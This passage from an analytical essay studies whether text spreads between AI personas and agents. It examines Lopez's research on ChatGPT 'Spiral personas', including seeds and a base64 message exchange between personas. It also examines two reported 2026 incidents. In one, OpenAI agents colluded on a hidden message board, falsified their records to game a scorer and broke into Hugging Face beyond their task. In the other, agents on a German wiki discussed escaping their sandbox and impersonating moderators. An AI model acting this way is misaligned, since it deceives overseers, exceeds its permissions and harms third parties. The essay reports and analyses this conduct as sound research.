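A platform could do this by hiding a harmless test post from a random half of the agents that would otherwise see it. Suppose 2% of agents write the test sentence without having seen it and 4% write it after seeing it. With about 1,140 agents in each group, the platform would detect the difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance threshold. Agents that saw the post might pass the sentence to those that didn't, which would make the effect look smaller. Assigning whole communities to one group or the other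 reduces this problem but requires more agents. To test for a second hop, the platform would also have to choose at random which agents see posts by those that took up the sentence.

Staggered access helps to rule out common causes, such as a new model or a change to the general instructions. The platform would divide agents into groups at random and show the text to one group on Monday, another on Wednesday and a third on Friday. A common cause would affect all three groups at once, so if each group changes only after its own date, the text is probably responsible. Moltbook could have released its own instruction changes this way. Zerhoudi and colleagues could then have compared agents on the old and new instructions.

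Outsiders can run a third kind of test without the platform's help, by giving fresh copies of the same model the same instructions but no access to the forum. Shalizi and Thomas recommend comparing real data with a "neutral model", a simulation that includes everything relevant except the effect in question, and fresh copies can serve as one for agents. If 30 out of 100 copies write the sentence about the light, contagion isn't needed to explain why fifty accounts have it. If none out of 1,000 does, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. The model must date from before the sentence became public, because a later one might have learned it in training.

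Fresh copies can also help with an old case if a complete log survives. An investigator could give the model exactly what Ben had in context before writing the sentence, run it 100 times, and then run it another 100 times with Ada's post removed. If the model writes the sentence in 60 runs with the post and only one without it, there is at least about a 98% chance that Ben needed Ada's post to write it. If the model writes the sentence in 30 runs without the post, that minimum falls to 50%. The investigator should also remove each of the other posts containing the sentence in turn, and then all the posts containing it at once, since any one of them may have been enough.

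## How far people carried the Spiral personas

Nobody ran such tests on the Spiral personas when ChatGPT users began posting about them in 2025. Most of the evidence about them comes from Adele Lopez, a software engineer. She describes many people copying text on a persona's behalf, but no case in which a persona clearly reached a new conversation without a person's help. Her evidence also suggests that many personas didn't come from another conversation.

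### Lopez's search

Lopez read through Reddit accounts and a few other websites by hand, avoiding AI tools in case they corrupted her records. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, she puts the number of accounts she looked through at "hundreds if not thousands". She said in the comments that she had recorded 115 cases and found many more that she hadn't yet recorded.

Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few over the next few months and a sudden rise at the start of April. Some of the accounts had long been dormant. In a typical case, somebody reported that ChatGPT had "awakened". In May the same person introduced the persona on several forums about AI sentience, with a short note of their own followed by a long manifesto in the persona's voice. By June they had a project, such as publishing seeds, founding a forum or campaigning for AI rights. By July some accounts posted almost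 nothing but AI-written text, and from August activity fell. Lopez warns that the timing varied a lot and that she arranged the stages partly for the sake of the story.

The first essay called the projects "a very consistent development", but her March 2026 follow-up, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, reports them in about 30% of cases.

### What the sample leaves out

Lopez could not sample at random because she had no list of everyone who might have had a Spiral persona. She found people because they posted, which is a serious problem for estimating how often personas get people to post. Suppose 10,000 users have a Spiral persona, and 1,000 of these personas urge their users to publish something. If 60% of those 1,000 users post and only 2% of the other 9,000 do, a search of Reddit can find 600 people from the first group and 180 from the second. Among those 780 people, 77% have personas that urge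 publication, compared with 10% of all 10,000 users.

She also didn't know the total number of cases. In the comments, she guessed with little confidence that there were 2,000 to 10,000. ChatGPT had about 800 million users by her figure, so this would be between one in 400,000 and one in 80,000 users. Another commenter pointed out that most people write little or nothing online. If people with Spiral personas post just as little, there could be more than a million of them, or one user in 800. Her much lower estimate makes sense only if the personas make people post far more than usual, and the sample can't establish that.

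Lopez had no comparison group. She names heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she doesn't report how common these were among similar Reddit users without a persona. The decline also lacks a comparison. Lopez chose the accounts she tracked because they were posting Spiral material, and CivAI reports that half have stopped since August 2025. Some of those would have stopped anyway, because people drop hobbies. Tracking accounts that took up another hobby in the same spring would show roughly how many.

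Lopez also had few transcripts of private conversations, and only one that seemed complete. In it, the user pasted in a seed and a persona appeared at once. In her view, the persona then manipulated him quite aggressively, and he began a project that seems to have involved spreading seeds. He described this as happening within 24 hours, though the transcript covers several weeks and is about 100,000 words long. Lopez adds that earlier chats, saved memories or special instructions may have influenced the model.

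This transcript is the best single piece of evidence for a cycle. It shows a seed producing a persona, and the persona's user then trying to spread more seeds. It doesn't show whether any stranger used them, so it documents one transmission and an attempt at a second, with a person moving the text both times.

### From one conversation to a stranger's chatbot

The route below combines steps that Lopez describes in different cases.

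| Step | Who writes the text | Who moves it |
|---|---|---|
| A persona appears during long conversations with GPT-4o | The model | Nobody |
| The conversation produces a seed | Usually the model | Nobody |
| The seed appears on Reddit | The model, with a note by the user | The first user |
| A stranger tries the seed | Nobody writes anything new | The stranger, by pasting it |
| The stranger's chatbot adopts a similar persona | The second model | Nobody |
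| The persona continues on another company's model | The second model, as a spore | The stranger |
| The two personas converse on Reddit | Both models | Both users, once per message |

For a seed to reach a stranger, one person must choose to post it and another to paste it. Most spores travel less far, because users generally make them to restore their own persona, though some users publish them widely.

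Of everything in the record, the conversations between personas most resemble direct contact. CivAI quotes a user who joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". That fits the sign-offs that seem to mark where to copy, but Reddit shows only which account posted a message, not whether a person pasted it. Lopez saw some accounts post much more often as the text became entirely AI-written, and a script could have done some of that posting. One commenter found it odd that models able to write code had not built their users a direct encrypted channel. If the models were trying to talk to each other, they were relying on people to pass the messages along.

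In one exchange, the personas switched to base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what the messages said. If so, they chose to send messages without knowing the contents, like the employee who unknowingly emails the worm's prompt. When Lopez decoded the exchange, she found a plan for people to spread the persona. It included "social propagation", with daily posts on X and Reddit and two articles a week on Medium. Newcomers' first task was to paste an "anchor", which Lopez takes to mean a seed, into several AI systems and report the results. She doesn't say whether anyone followed the plan.

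### What the models contributed

Lopez thinks models wrote the vast majority of the text in these posts and often seem to have been the first to suggest moving a persona to another company's model. She also argues that most users who began projects weren't the kind of people to start one. If she is right, the models did more than provide material for users to share.

Her evidence that models wrote the posts is stronger than her evidence that they initiated them. A reader can often recognise the model's style in a public post, but only the private conversation shows whether the model proposed posting it or the user asked for something to post. One commenter who had been through such an episode said ChatGPT constantly offered to turn its own text into a pamphlet or tract. Chatbots often end replies by offering to do more, so these offers needn't come from a persona with a plan. The same person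 had asked the model to condense the persona into a short string because full transcripts took up too much space, so in that case the user came up with the idea of a spore and the model supplied the wording.

People can write seeds too. Another commenter wrote one by imitating the published examples, and it worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only when it included a line telling the model not to respond until it could "see". Without that line, Claude seemed to detect that something was odd and didn't follow the seed.

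### Why people might choose to copy

The users' behavior looks more like devotion to a private companion than a shared enthusiasm, although the simplest explanation is that they enjoyed these texts and shared them as people share fan fiction. Lopez agrees that many people like GPT-4o's style. But she found that many of the forums had about ten subscribers and hardly anyone posting except the founder, and that users rarely wrote about anybody else's AI. Some users were upset to find their insights in other people's posts and thought someone had leaked or stolen them, whereas a fan of the genre would presumably have been pleased to find more of it. This is hard to reconcile with The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, which quotes a description of users working "in tandem" to spread a gospel.

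One commenter under *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that the essay analysed the texts closely but said little about what the users believed. If someone thinks a sentient being is in trouble and that posting its words will help, they have an ordinary reason to post them. The commenter compared the essay to an account of Christianity that describes how believers reproduce the Bible but never mentions that they think it is true.

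Another commenter defended the approach, arguing that claims of sentience spread if they move people to repeat them, whether or not the claims are true. The first commenter replied that this still depends on people's choices, and that a theory has to explain why people pass on this text rather than the hundreds of others they meet. This seems right. Without such an explanation, "it spread because it was good at spreading" doesn't let us predict which text will spread next.

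Lopez replied that users' consent and good intentions don't settle whether a persona is a parasite, since an infected ant might also feel happy and want to share the feeling. She thinks altruism and curiosity explain much of the behaviour, along with a sense of importance that the AI planted and reinforced. Others thought the AI had more likely reinforced a feeling the users already had. Lopez agreed that interviews would help, but the essay contains none. When a commenter asked for data behind her claim that most cases were clearly parasitic, she said it was her own assessment and softened the claim.

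The two sides are partly answering different questions. Lopez calls a persona "parasitic" only if it harms its user, which is a separate matter from how its text spreads. A person who posts a manifesto because a chatbot flattered them has still chosen to post it, so the copying is human-mediated even if Lopez is right about the flattery. People's reasons for posting do affect what would stop the spread. If they post out of concern for an AI they believe is suffering, telling them that thousands of others get the same speech may work better than removing the posts.

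### Selection without intent

A persona's text could also become better at getting copied without anyone designing it to be, even if the model has no plan and the user has no unusual tastes. Several commenters argued this, one of whom compared the process to chain letters. Models produce very varied text, some of which happens to include requests to share it, and those passages will be over-represented among the ones people see.

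One round of this filtering almost certainly happened, because passages that nobody shared aren't on Reddit. A stronger claim is that people became more likely to copy the seeds over many rounds, because the most copied seeds left more descendants. Showing this would take a family tree of seeds, like the ones for the photocopied letters, in which the changes that people kept were those that led more people to copy the seed. Neither of Lopez's accounts includes such a tree.

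An experiment with agents gives some indirect evidence. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a language model write prompts meant to spread a belief or an action among agents, then repeatedly selected the prompts that spread best and had the model rewrite them. The selected prompts were full of language that recalls the Spiral personas, such as resonance, echoes and memories that must survive. To test whether selection had produced this language, the researchers compared these prompts with new ones that had not been selected for spread. They generated some of the new prompts with a reworded request that no longer mentioned agents losing their memory between sessions.

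| Theme | Unselected, original request | Unselected, reworded request | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves, echoes, mirrors | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 96% | 53% | 99% |
| A coming convergence or unity | 50% | 45% | 14% |

The theme of resonance was no more common after selection than before it, and convergence was much rarer. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the model mostly put the themes in from the start. Most other models they tried did the same, with Llama 3.3 an exception. Prompts stripped of the themes tended to spread less well, especially harmful prompts, although some prompts without them spread very well. So the themes may help a little, but their presence in a text is poor evidence that it was selected over others.

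These prompts had to persuade other agents, whereas a Spiral seed had to persuade one person to post it and another to paste it. An experiment on selection by people would need human readers to decide what to share.

### Predictions from parasitology

In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas tries to make the selection account testable. A text spreads less well if its user breaks down, he argues, but this matters more on some routes than on others. A persona in a long private relationship depends on its user coming back, so it should become fairly mild. One that spreads through public posts depends on its user only until they post, so it can be more harmful. Text aimed at future training data can be the most harmful, because it no longer depends on a user once somebody has uploaded it.

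From this he predicts that separate strains will develop for different routes and audiences. Habits that help transmission, such as seeking continuity and spreading seeds, should persist while spirals and alchemical symbols drift. If companies suppress the personas, evasive variants should appear within months. Harm should divide into very mild and severe cases with fewer in between, though he is least sure of this prediction. He says that if the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026, selection was probably weak, and that if single personas commonly use several routes, parasitology isn't a useful guide.

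Few commentators have committed themselves so clearly, but the test is hard to run. Lopez's projects already combined several routes in 2025, so anyone who found personas mixing routes in 2026 would need to know how much they mixed them before. That requires her case records. The essay contained little of this data, as a commenter's request for an anonymised table of dates, accounts and forums shows. The follow-up reports how many accounts stopped posting, but not whether the rest had changed.

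Some results would also be ambiguous. If spiral imagery persists, that may be because models keep producing it, as Papadopoulos and colleagues' findings suggest they might. An evasive variant could arise through selection, or a user who knows what the filter blocks could have written it. Douglas himself notes that a small community with days or weeks between copies may not have gone through enough generations for strains to form.

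### Personas that needed no seed

Lopez thinks almost any model will produce a Spiral persona for a user who tries to get one, but that only GPT-4o selected such personas "out of nowhere". The follow-up says the behaviour "usually" began spontaneously. This seems to conflict with her remark that users in the few transcripts she found had often started with a seed. Both can be true if people who experiment with seeds are more likely to publish their transcripts. But she couldn't see how most cases began, so "usually" is an impression.

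The timing gives the claim some support. GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, but Lopez mainly suspects that an update on 27 March 2025 caused the surge. She also considers the memory feature of 10 April, which came slightly too late to explain the start. The update that many people blamed for excessive flattery came later still, in late April. A change to the model would reach all its users at once, which fits a sudden rise. However, Lopez gives no count of cases by date, and without one, a small number of cases that doubles every week can look just as sudden.

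Similar themes appeared outside these communities. When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, their conversations drifted towards mysticism and sometimes spirals. Commenters pointed out that the related model Sonnet 4 probably hadn't learned from anything written after January 2025, so it is unlikely to have picked up the theme from the April posts. Another commenter had recorded models writing about recursion, strange loops and their own awareness as early as 2023. He had never seen them use "the Ache", a term Spiral personas often use for the lack of memory between chats. The term may therefore be peculiar to GPT-4o, or it may have spread.

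A commenter under *Persona Parasitology* suggested how a model might come to behave this way without any selection among seeds. Vaguely spiritual text is common in training data and holds some people's attention very well, so a model trained to win users' approval could learn to produce it whenever a conversation leaned that way.

Lopez's trials of seeds don't show which explanation is right. She tried "a few" on ChatGPT 5, and about half the attempts produced a persona with the right sort of feel. If that means three successes in six attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. She also reports no trials with other mystical prompts for comparison. A commenter did something close to this when he pasted New Age prose from a parody generator into two models, and both answered with more mysticism. Scrambled sentences from two occult books had no such effect. So a coherent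 passage in the right style may be enough, even if it has no connection with an earlier persona.

Checking which traits a new persona inherits would be more informative. If strangers who paste the same seed get the same name, doctrine and odd turns of phrase, the seed carried them, but if they get only the general style, the model probably supplied most of it.

The loss of GPT-4o is a weak test of the three explanations because it would have reduced posting under any of them. People would have lost a companion they liked, a source of new seeds and a model that produced personas unprompted. OpenAI also brought the model back within days of retiring it on 7 August 2025, so its absence alone doesn't explain a decline that lasted into 2026, although users suspected that the restored version was weaker.

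### The May 2026 critique

*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) praises the cataloguing but disputes the inferences, starting with the one about the Ache. Lopez thought the term's wide use might mean that the personas were describing a real experience. The critique argues that models share most of their training data, and that the Reddit posts gave users and models more text in common. Agreement between models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between people who had no common source.

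That is a good objection to treating the Ache as evidence of experience, but its two parts differ on whether the word spread. Shared training data would let the same word arise repeatedly without contact, while shared posts would let people carry it from one conversation to another.

The critique also disputes Lopez's treatment of the persona as the agent and the model as its substrate. If GPT-4o started most cases while other models could only continue them, the model strongly influenced which personas appeared. Lopez's own observation supports this, and it is another reason not to assume that each persona came from an earlier one.

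It proposes two experiments. The cheaper one is to ask models from before the boom neutral questions about the gap between chats and see whether they produce anything like the Ache. The other is to train two otherwise identical models, one with the Spiral material from after April 2025 and one without. Either would help show what a model produces without exposure to the communities, though the first depends on the older models still being available. The experiments would not show how many users pasted a seed.

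Newer models are less suitable because they may have learned the material in training. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that this may not take much text, citing an eye condition that academics invented in 2024 and described in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots later presented the condition as real. CivAI reports that GPT-4o takes up Spiral themes with no seed and little encouragement, but it doesn't describe the trials or say which version Lopez used, so later training may have contributed.

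### Why there is no percentage

Wherever Lopez's descriptions show how a text moved from one conversation to another, a person moved it. This doesn't establish that people carried every hop, or even that fewer than 2.6% of hops were autonomous. The rule used earlier for fresh copies of a model would give that 2.6% limit only if Lopez had observed 115 hops from a random sample, all carried by people. Her 115 cases weren't a random sample, and for most of them she had no record of how the persona began.

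The share of hops that people carried is also different from the share of personas that copying explains. Suppose that 80 of the 115 personas arose unprompted and 35 came from pasted seeds. People would have carried every hop, but only about 30% of the personas would have come from one. Reports that describe all the personas as products of contagion or human copying can miss that the other 70% arose unprompted.

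There seems to be no published count of these routes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is based on chat logs, which Lopez mostly lacked, but it covers delusional conversations, and Lopez considers AI-related psychosis a distinct phenomenon that only overlaps with the Spiral personas. OpenAI could get much closer to a count if it still has the conversations from spring 2025. It could take a random sample of those in which a Spiral persona appeared and check how many contained a seed before the persona did. It would also have to check saved memories and custom instructions, since a user could have pasted the seed weeks earlier in a different chat.

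## Two incidents in which agents passed text to each other

In two incidents in 2026, agents wrote to one another without a user carrying the text between them. In July, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A few weeks earlier, another large group of agents had filled DSEWiki, a dormant German programming wiki, with messages. OpenAI let outside investigators read its logs of the Hugging Face incident, which are the kind of logs missing for the Spiral personas. The public account of the DSEWiki incident comes mostly from the wiki's own pages.

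### The July message board

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The ExploitGym paper estimates that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages in an internal system they all used. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

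Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 left a request for ideas about its task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same place. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Much of this work was meant to fool the program that would score the agents. They soon had a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. Some hoped that files held by Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack on the company.

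### Agents that changed course after reading the board

In a typical transcript, an agent working alone on its task comes across the messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Agents like this one quickly worked out how to post their own messages.

The attack shows a sharper change. Early on 11 July, an agent called 38148c found a way to make a Hugging Face server release private data. A second agent, CURRENT, reproduced the method and posted its result. A third, MARB051, saw the post, wrote in its reasoning that this was more important than its current project, and switched to the attack. It then posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% quickly joined, although some may have taken part only briefly.

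In this sequence, a method spread in two successive hops, with each agent putting it in its own words. CURRENT took the method from 38148c and passed it to MARB051, which acted on it. No person asked for any of this, since the agents' instructions told them to use the specified flaw and nothing else. If the full logs match the published account, the sequence reaches grade 5, autonomous propagation, on the scale of evidence set out earlier.

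Most agents didn't need an order to join. The investigators had a language model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, but only 25 as motivated by an assignment or a division of labour. Nobody checked these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, news of an opportunity was usually enough. The example of other agents may also have mattered. One agent noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

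Some agents read the messages and declined. One recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner, and the agent that had proposed it complied.

OpenAI selected nearly all of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so there is no comparison group to show how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face without reading about it there. Tens of thousands of agents ran and only about 1,200 posted, so OpenAI's logs should include many agents that never saw the board. Even without that comparison, coincidence is unlikely to explain why agents with different tasks, many of them already busy with other projects, turned to the same target within hours of the first successful attempt.

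### Inventions and copies on the same board

Agents set up message boards more than once. Another group of agents had started leaving messages in a different part of the system about five hours before PHASEONE10841 did, and PHASEONE10841 didn't know about them. Agents had also used a board there in June, which OpenAI said it had erased on 6 July. Several people at OpenAI told the investigators that the models involved had tended to improvise such boards since at least May.

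An agent's account of how something spread can be wrong in either direction. PHASEONE10841 saw the replies to its request and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think PHASEONE10841's own message had inspired the other agents.

Mailboxes are the clearest example of a convention that agents both invented and copied. On the evening of 9 July, one agent set aside a place on the board for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, an agent called 23619E did the same. In its reasoning, it described this as a new convention, and the investigators believe the first mailbox hadn't inspired it. Another mailbox appeared about eight hours after that. Seven minutes later, a different agent looked at that one, wrote that it would adopt the idea and created its own, which is the earliest clear copy the investigators found.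 Someone who had only the board could easily mistake the mailboxes for a single chain of copying.

Digital signatures spread faster. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name, and an agent called CDA23 then announced that future go-ahead messages would need a signature. At 07:33 UTC, it posted a key that others could use to check its signatures. Five agents had posted keys by 08:00, 14 by 09:00 and 19 by 09:51. This gradual build-up from one agent is more consistent with the practice passing between agents than with a change in everyone's instructions. However, all 18 later agents may have been responding directly to CDA23, which would make this a broadcast rather than a chain. The investigators report that the first signature scheme inspired one later agent, but the published list of keys doesn't show which agents had read whose messages.

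How an agent presented a discovery may have affected whether others adopted it. At least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify parts of their own records before another agent announced the method that spread. That agent had posted ready-made code with documentation, and the earlier ones apparently had not. By the end of 9 July, at least 30 agents had falsified something.

The closest thing to an instruction to spread in this incident came from an agent called PHASEONE[big]. (The investigators removed part of its name at OpenAI's request.) Another agent, 49903, had suggested that agents about to finish their tasks could arrange to send the board information about how the scorer treated them. Several tried it on 9 July, and then the idea largely died out. PHASEONE[big] read their reports and told other agents to recruit volunteers, one of which eventually sent back part of the command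 that ran the scorer. The idea apparently passed from 49903 to PHASEONE[big], then to a recruiter and finally to the volunteer.

Those orders did lead agents to pass on a request, but it asked volunteers to run an experiment and not to recruit anyone else, so each round of recruitment ended with those volunteers. The idea had already faded once before PHASEONE[big] revived it, which suggests that it depended on an organiser. Such organisers could reach many agents; of 30 chosen at random, nine had at some point received an assignment that came from PHASEONE[big], directly or through others.

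### How far to trust the transcripts

The investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts, all containing the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. People could read only a small part of this material. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and the investigators checked selected passages. They found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It had also taken part in the incident, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. These problems affect claims about why an agent did something more than they affect message counts, which a text search can check.

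To test how complete the transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. They estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The first sets of transcripts were much less complete. OpenAI initially selected about 285 transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion. It later checked about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and could trace only 25% of them to agents in that selection. A simpler search, similar to one the investigators had proposed, produced the fuller set. If the work had ended after the planned two days, the investigators would have lacked transcripts for most of the agents discussing the attack. Other outside investigators should therefore test a company's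 selection of records against a second source.

Agents had falsified part of the record in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The true share is probably higher, since the search missed some known cases. Every falsification the investigators found was a small and obvious test, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than human readers. More thorough falsification might have left no trace. The evidence for a hop is strongest when the message appears on the board and in the transcripts of both the agent that wrote it and the agent that read it, because falsifying one transcript would not be enough to invent the hop. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in a way that mattered, but can't rule it out.

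OpenAI also chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance and could remove any information that wasn't public. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the others are paraphrases. METR took no payment, though Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but that they stand by the conclusions.

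The investigation didn't cover the agents' training, which is the most important gap in the evidence for contagion. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why so many of them followed messages from unfamiliar senders.

### Thousands of messages on a German wiki

The attack on Hugging Face led Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen to look for other agents on the open web. They published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the collusion.wiki report mentioned earlier, on 4 September 2026. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) reports that they asked Kimi K3, a model from another company, where agents with restricted web access might still be able to write. Its answers were forums, bulletin boards and early wikis.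 When they asked for examples, the second wiki program in its reply was the one DSEWiki appears to use.

| Date in 2026 | Event in Willison's summary |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on a wiki's practice page |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting lists of links on DSEWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and clears them away as spam |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits in the following week |
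| 19 June | Agents notice deletions and make backup copies of pages |
| 22 June | Activity stops |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits appears, on a different topic |

The agents were apparently doing web research under a time limit and left answers for one another. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* adds that some posts discussed getting around the agents' restrictions, attacking the wiki and impersonating its moderators.

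Reports give different totals partly because they count different things. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives about 18,000 posts but nearly 17,000 agent edits. These totals can differ because an edit is one saved change to a page and can contain several messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* cites Reuters for a figure of more than 15,000 edits, which is consistent with nearly 17,000. Reports also differ on how long the activity lasted. The first and last posts on DSEWiki were 39 days apart, or about six weeks, while the "two months" in The Next Web's title is closer to the 52 days counted from the first test edits. Some errors are harder to explain. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts the start in 2024, and a duplicate entry, OECD's *OpenAI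 AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), puts it in 2023.

The posts carry about 3,700 names that the agents gave themselves, or roughly one name for every five posts. The number of agents could be higher or lower, because one agent could have used several names and several agents could have shared one. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues were also unsure at first whether each name on the July board belonged to a single agent. They had to match messages to transcripts before they became fairly confident that it usually did. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that matching for DSEWiki.

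### Whether the wiki agents belonged to OpenAI

OpenAI could identify the agents in the July incident from its own logs. Outsiders had to infer who ran the agents on DSEWiki, and each of their clues had an alternative explanation.

The names were the most obvious clue to whose agents these were. They included "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", and Fortune (2026) reports that about half referred to OpenAI. But anyone, including a hoaxer or another company's agent, can sign a wiki post with any name. The names are better evidence that OpenAI's agents weren't trying to hide whose they were.

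The addresses were harder to fake. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. Many other organisations use it too, and a single operator would normally post everything from the same service, so the number of edits is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose OpenAI's agents would almost certainly post from Azure, and one in four other possible operators would too. The addresses would then multiply the odds in favour of OpenAI by about four, whether there were 100 edits or 17,000. They also help to rule out a crowd of unrelated pranksters, who would probably have used a mix of services. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years, so there was little ordinary activity to confuse with the agents' posts.

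The posts' content was probably the best public clue. Some posts described the agents' restrictions in enough technical detail for Willison to work out part of the set-up. An outsider would have struggled to invent such details and keep them consistent over thousands of posts, although only OpenAI could confirm them. The dates also fit, since the research model had been improvising message boards since at least May.

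OpenAI's response made the attribution much stronger. Willison quotes a Reuters report in which people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's officials had known about the incident for weeks. Some also said others at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to investigate more widely. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation of "the incident", but didn't deny in the quoted statement that the agents were OpenAI's. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported on 10 September that OpenAI had acknowledged the German wiki.

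This acknowledgement doesn't cover the other sites that people began finding within hours. Fortune (2026) described agents "seemingly built by OpenAI" on several more websites, with activity before and after the period covered by the first report. Axios noted that nobody had traced most of these sites to a company and that many of the finds were unconfirmed. Similar messages on a similar wiki could come from another company's agents, which have also improvised message boards. Anything posted after 4 September could also come from a person imitating the published examples.

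Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, suggests that agents will increasingly create their own ways to communicate as they become more capable. That may be right, but these two incidents are weak evidence of a general trend. Both involve agents from one company, OpenAI, over the same few months, and a single feature of how it trained its models could have caused both.

### How agents reached the wiki

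Thousands of posts on one wiki don't show how each agent got there. Some agents may have found a link or message that another agent had left elsewhere, in which case text passed between them before they reached the wiki. Others may have searched for a site they could write to and found this one independently. That is plausible because Kimi K3, a model from a different company, suggested the right kind of software when asked. Its answers don't explain why so many agents chose this wiki over others that used the same software.

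Willison offers a third possibility, that the agents learned about the wiki in training. OpenAI appears to have been training them by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. If agents that used the wiki finished more tasks in time, training would have strengthened the habit of going there. Later agents could then have gone to the wiki without reading about it first. An outsider would see more and more agents arriving, as if they were telling each other about the wiki.

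A shared habit could also explain why agents on the July board began their messages with "zz" and agents on DSEWiki put "ZZZ" at the start of their backup pages. Each group had a practical reason to do this, so the same models could have arrived at the same letters twice without the convention spreading from one group to the other. The tool that most agents used to read the July board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so messages beginning with "zz" came first. On DSEWiki, a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so pages beginning with "ZZZ" would last longest.

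### Shared methods and self-replicating prompts

The backup copies on DSEWiki come closest to self-preserving text. One agent posted a notice saying where to find the copy if a page disappeared, but didn't ask readers to make more. If other agents began making their own backups because they read the notice, the practice of copying spread from one agent to another. But each could instead have noticed the deletions independently. The public pages show which copy came first but not who had read the notice.

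On the July board, agents shared methods mostly because the methods were useful to them or to others. Agents often gave away discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and their reasoning refers to helping "peers" or "the collective". This willingness came from the agents rather than from any particular message. Readers copy a self-replicating prompt even if they have no use for it, whereas sharing that depends on usefulness tends to stop when the use ends. For example, PHASEONE[big] appears to have lost interest in the attack once other agents found no connection between Hugging Face and the programs they were supposed to break into, though its transcript ends shortly afterwards.

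The messages also depended on readers very similar to their writers. PHASEONE10841's first request was so short that Wijk and colleagues thought other agents might find it hard to follow, but they often saw agents understand such messages immediately. They suggest that the agents shared enough context because they ran on the same or similar models and worked on similar tasks. An agent with a different model and an ordinary office task might have ignored the request or failed to understand it.

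The agents relayed the messages themselves, but people created almost all the conditions that made this possible. OpenAI launched the agents in large numbers, gave many of them impossible tasks, let some run for days and connected them to the same internal system. More agents joined the July board when OpenAI launched new groups on 10 and 11 July. Activity fell sharply after many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process had ended their runs. The surge and sudden halt on DSEWiki may also reflect the start and end of a training run. These activity curves can't be used to estimate a reproduction number, because they partly measure how many agents OpenAI was running.

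A message board also works differently from an infection that passes from one carrier to the next. Messages stay on the board after their author stops running, and a new agent can read messages from hundreds of others at once, so what it picks up often has no single source. Shutting down one agent would leave its posts in place, while closing the board would cut off all its readers.

### Log entries that would settle the open questions

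OpenAI's transcripts could separate most of these explanations for both incidents, if it has kept those from May and June.

| Explanation | What the logs would contain | July board | DSEWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent took the idea from another | The message in the agent's context, followed by a change in its behaviour that uses the message's details | Found in several cases | No public transcripts |
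| The agent worked it out independently | The same idea in its reasoning before it read about it | Found for the board and the mailboxes | No public transcripts |
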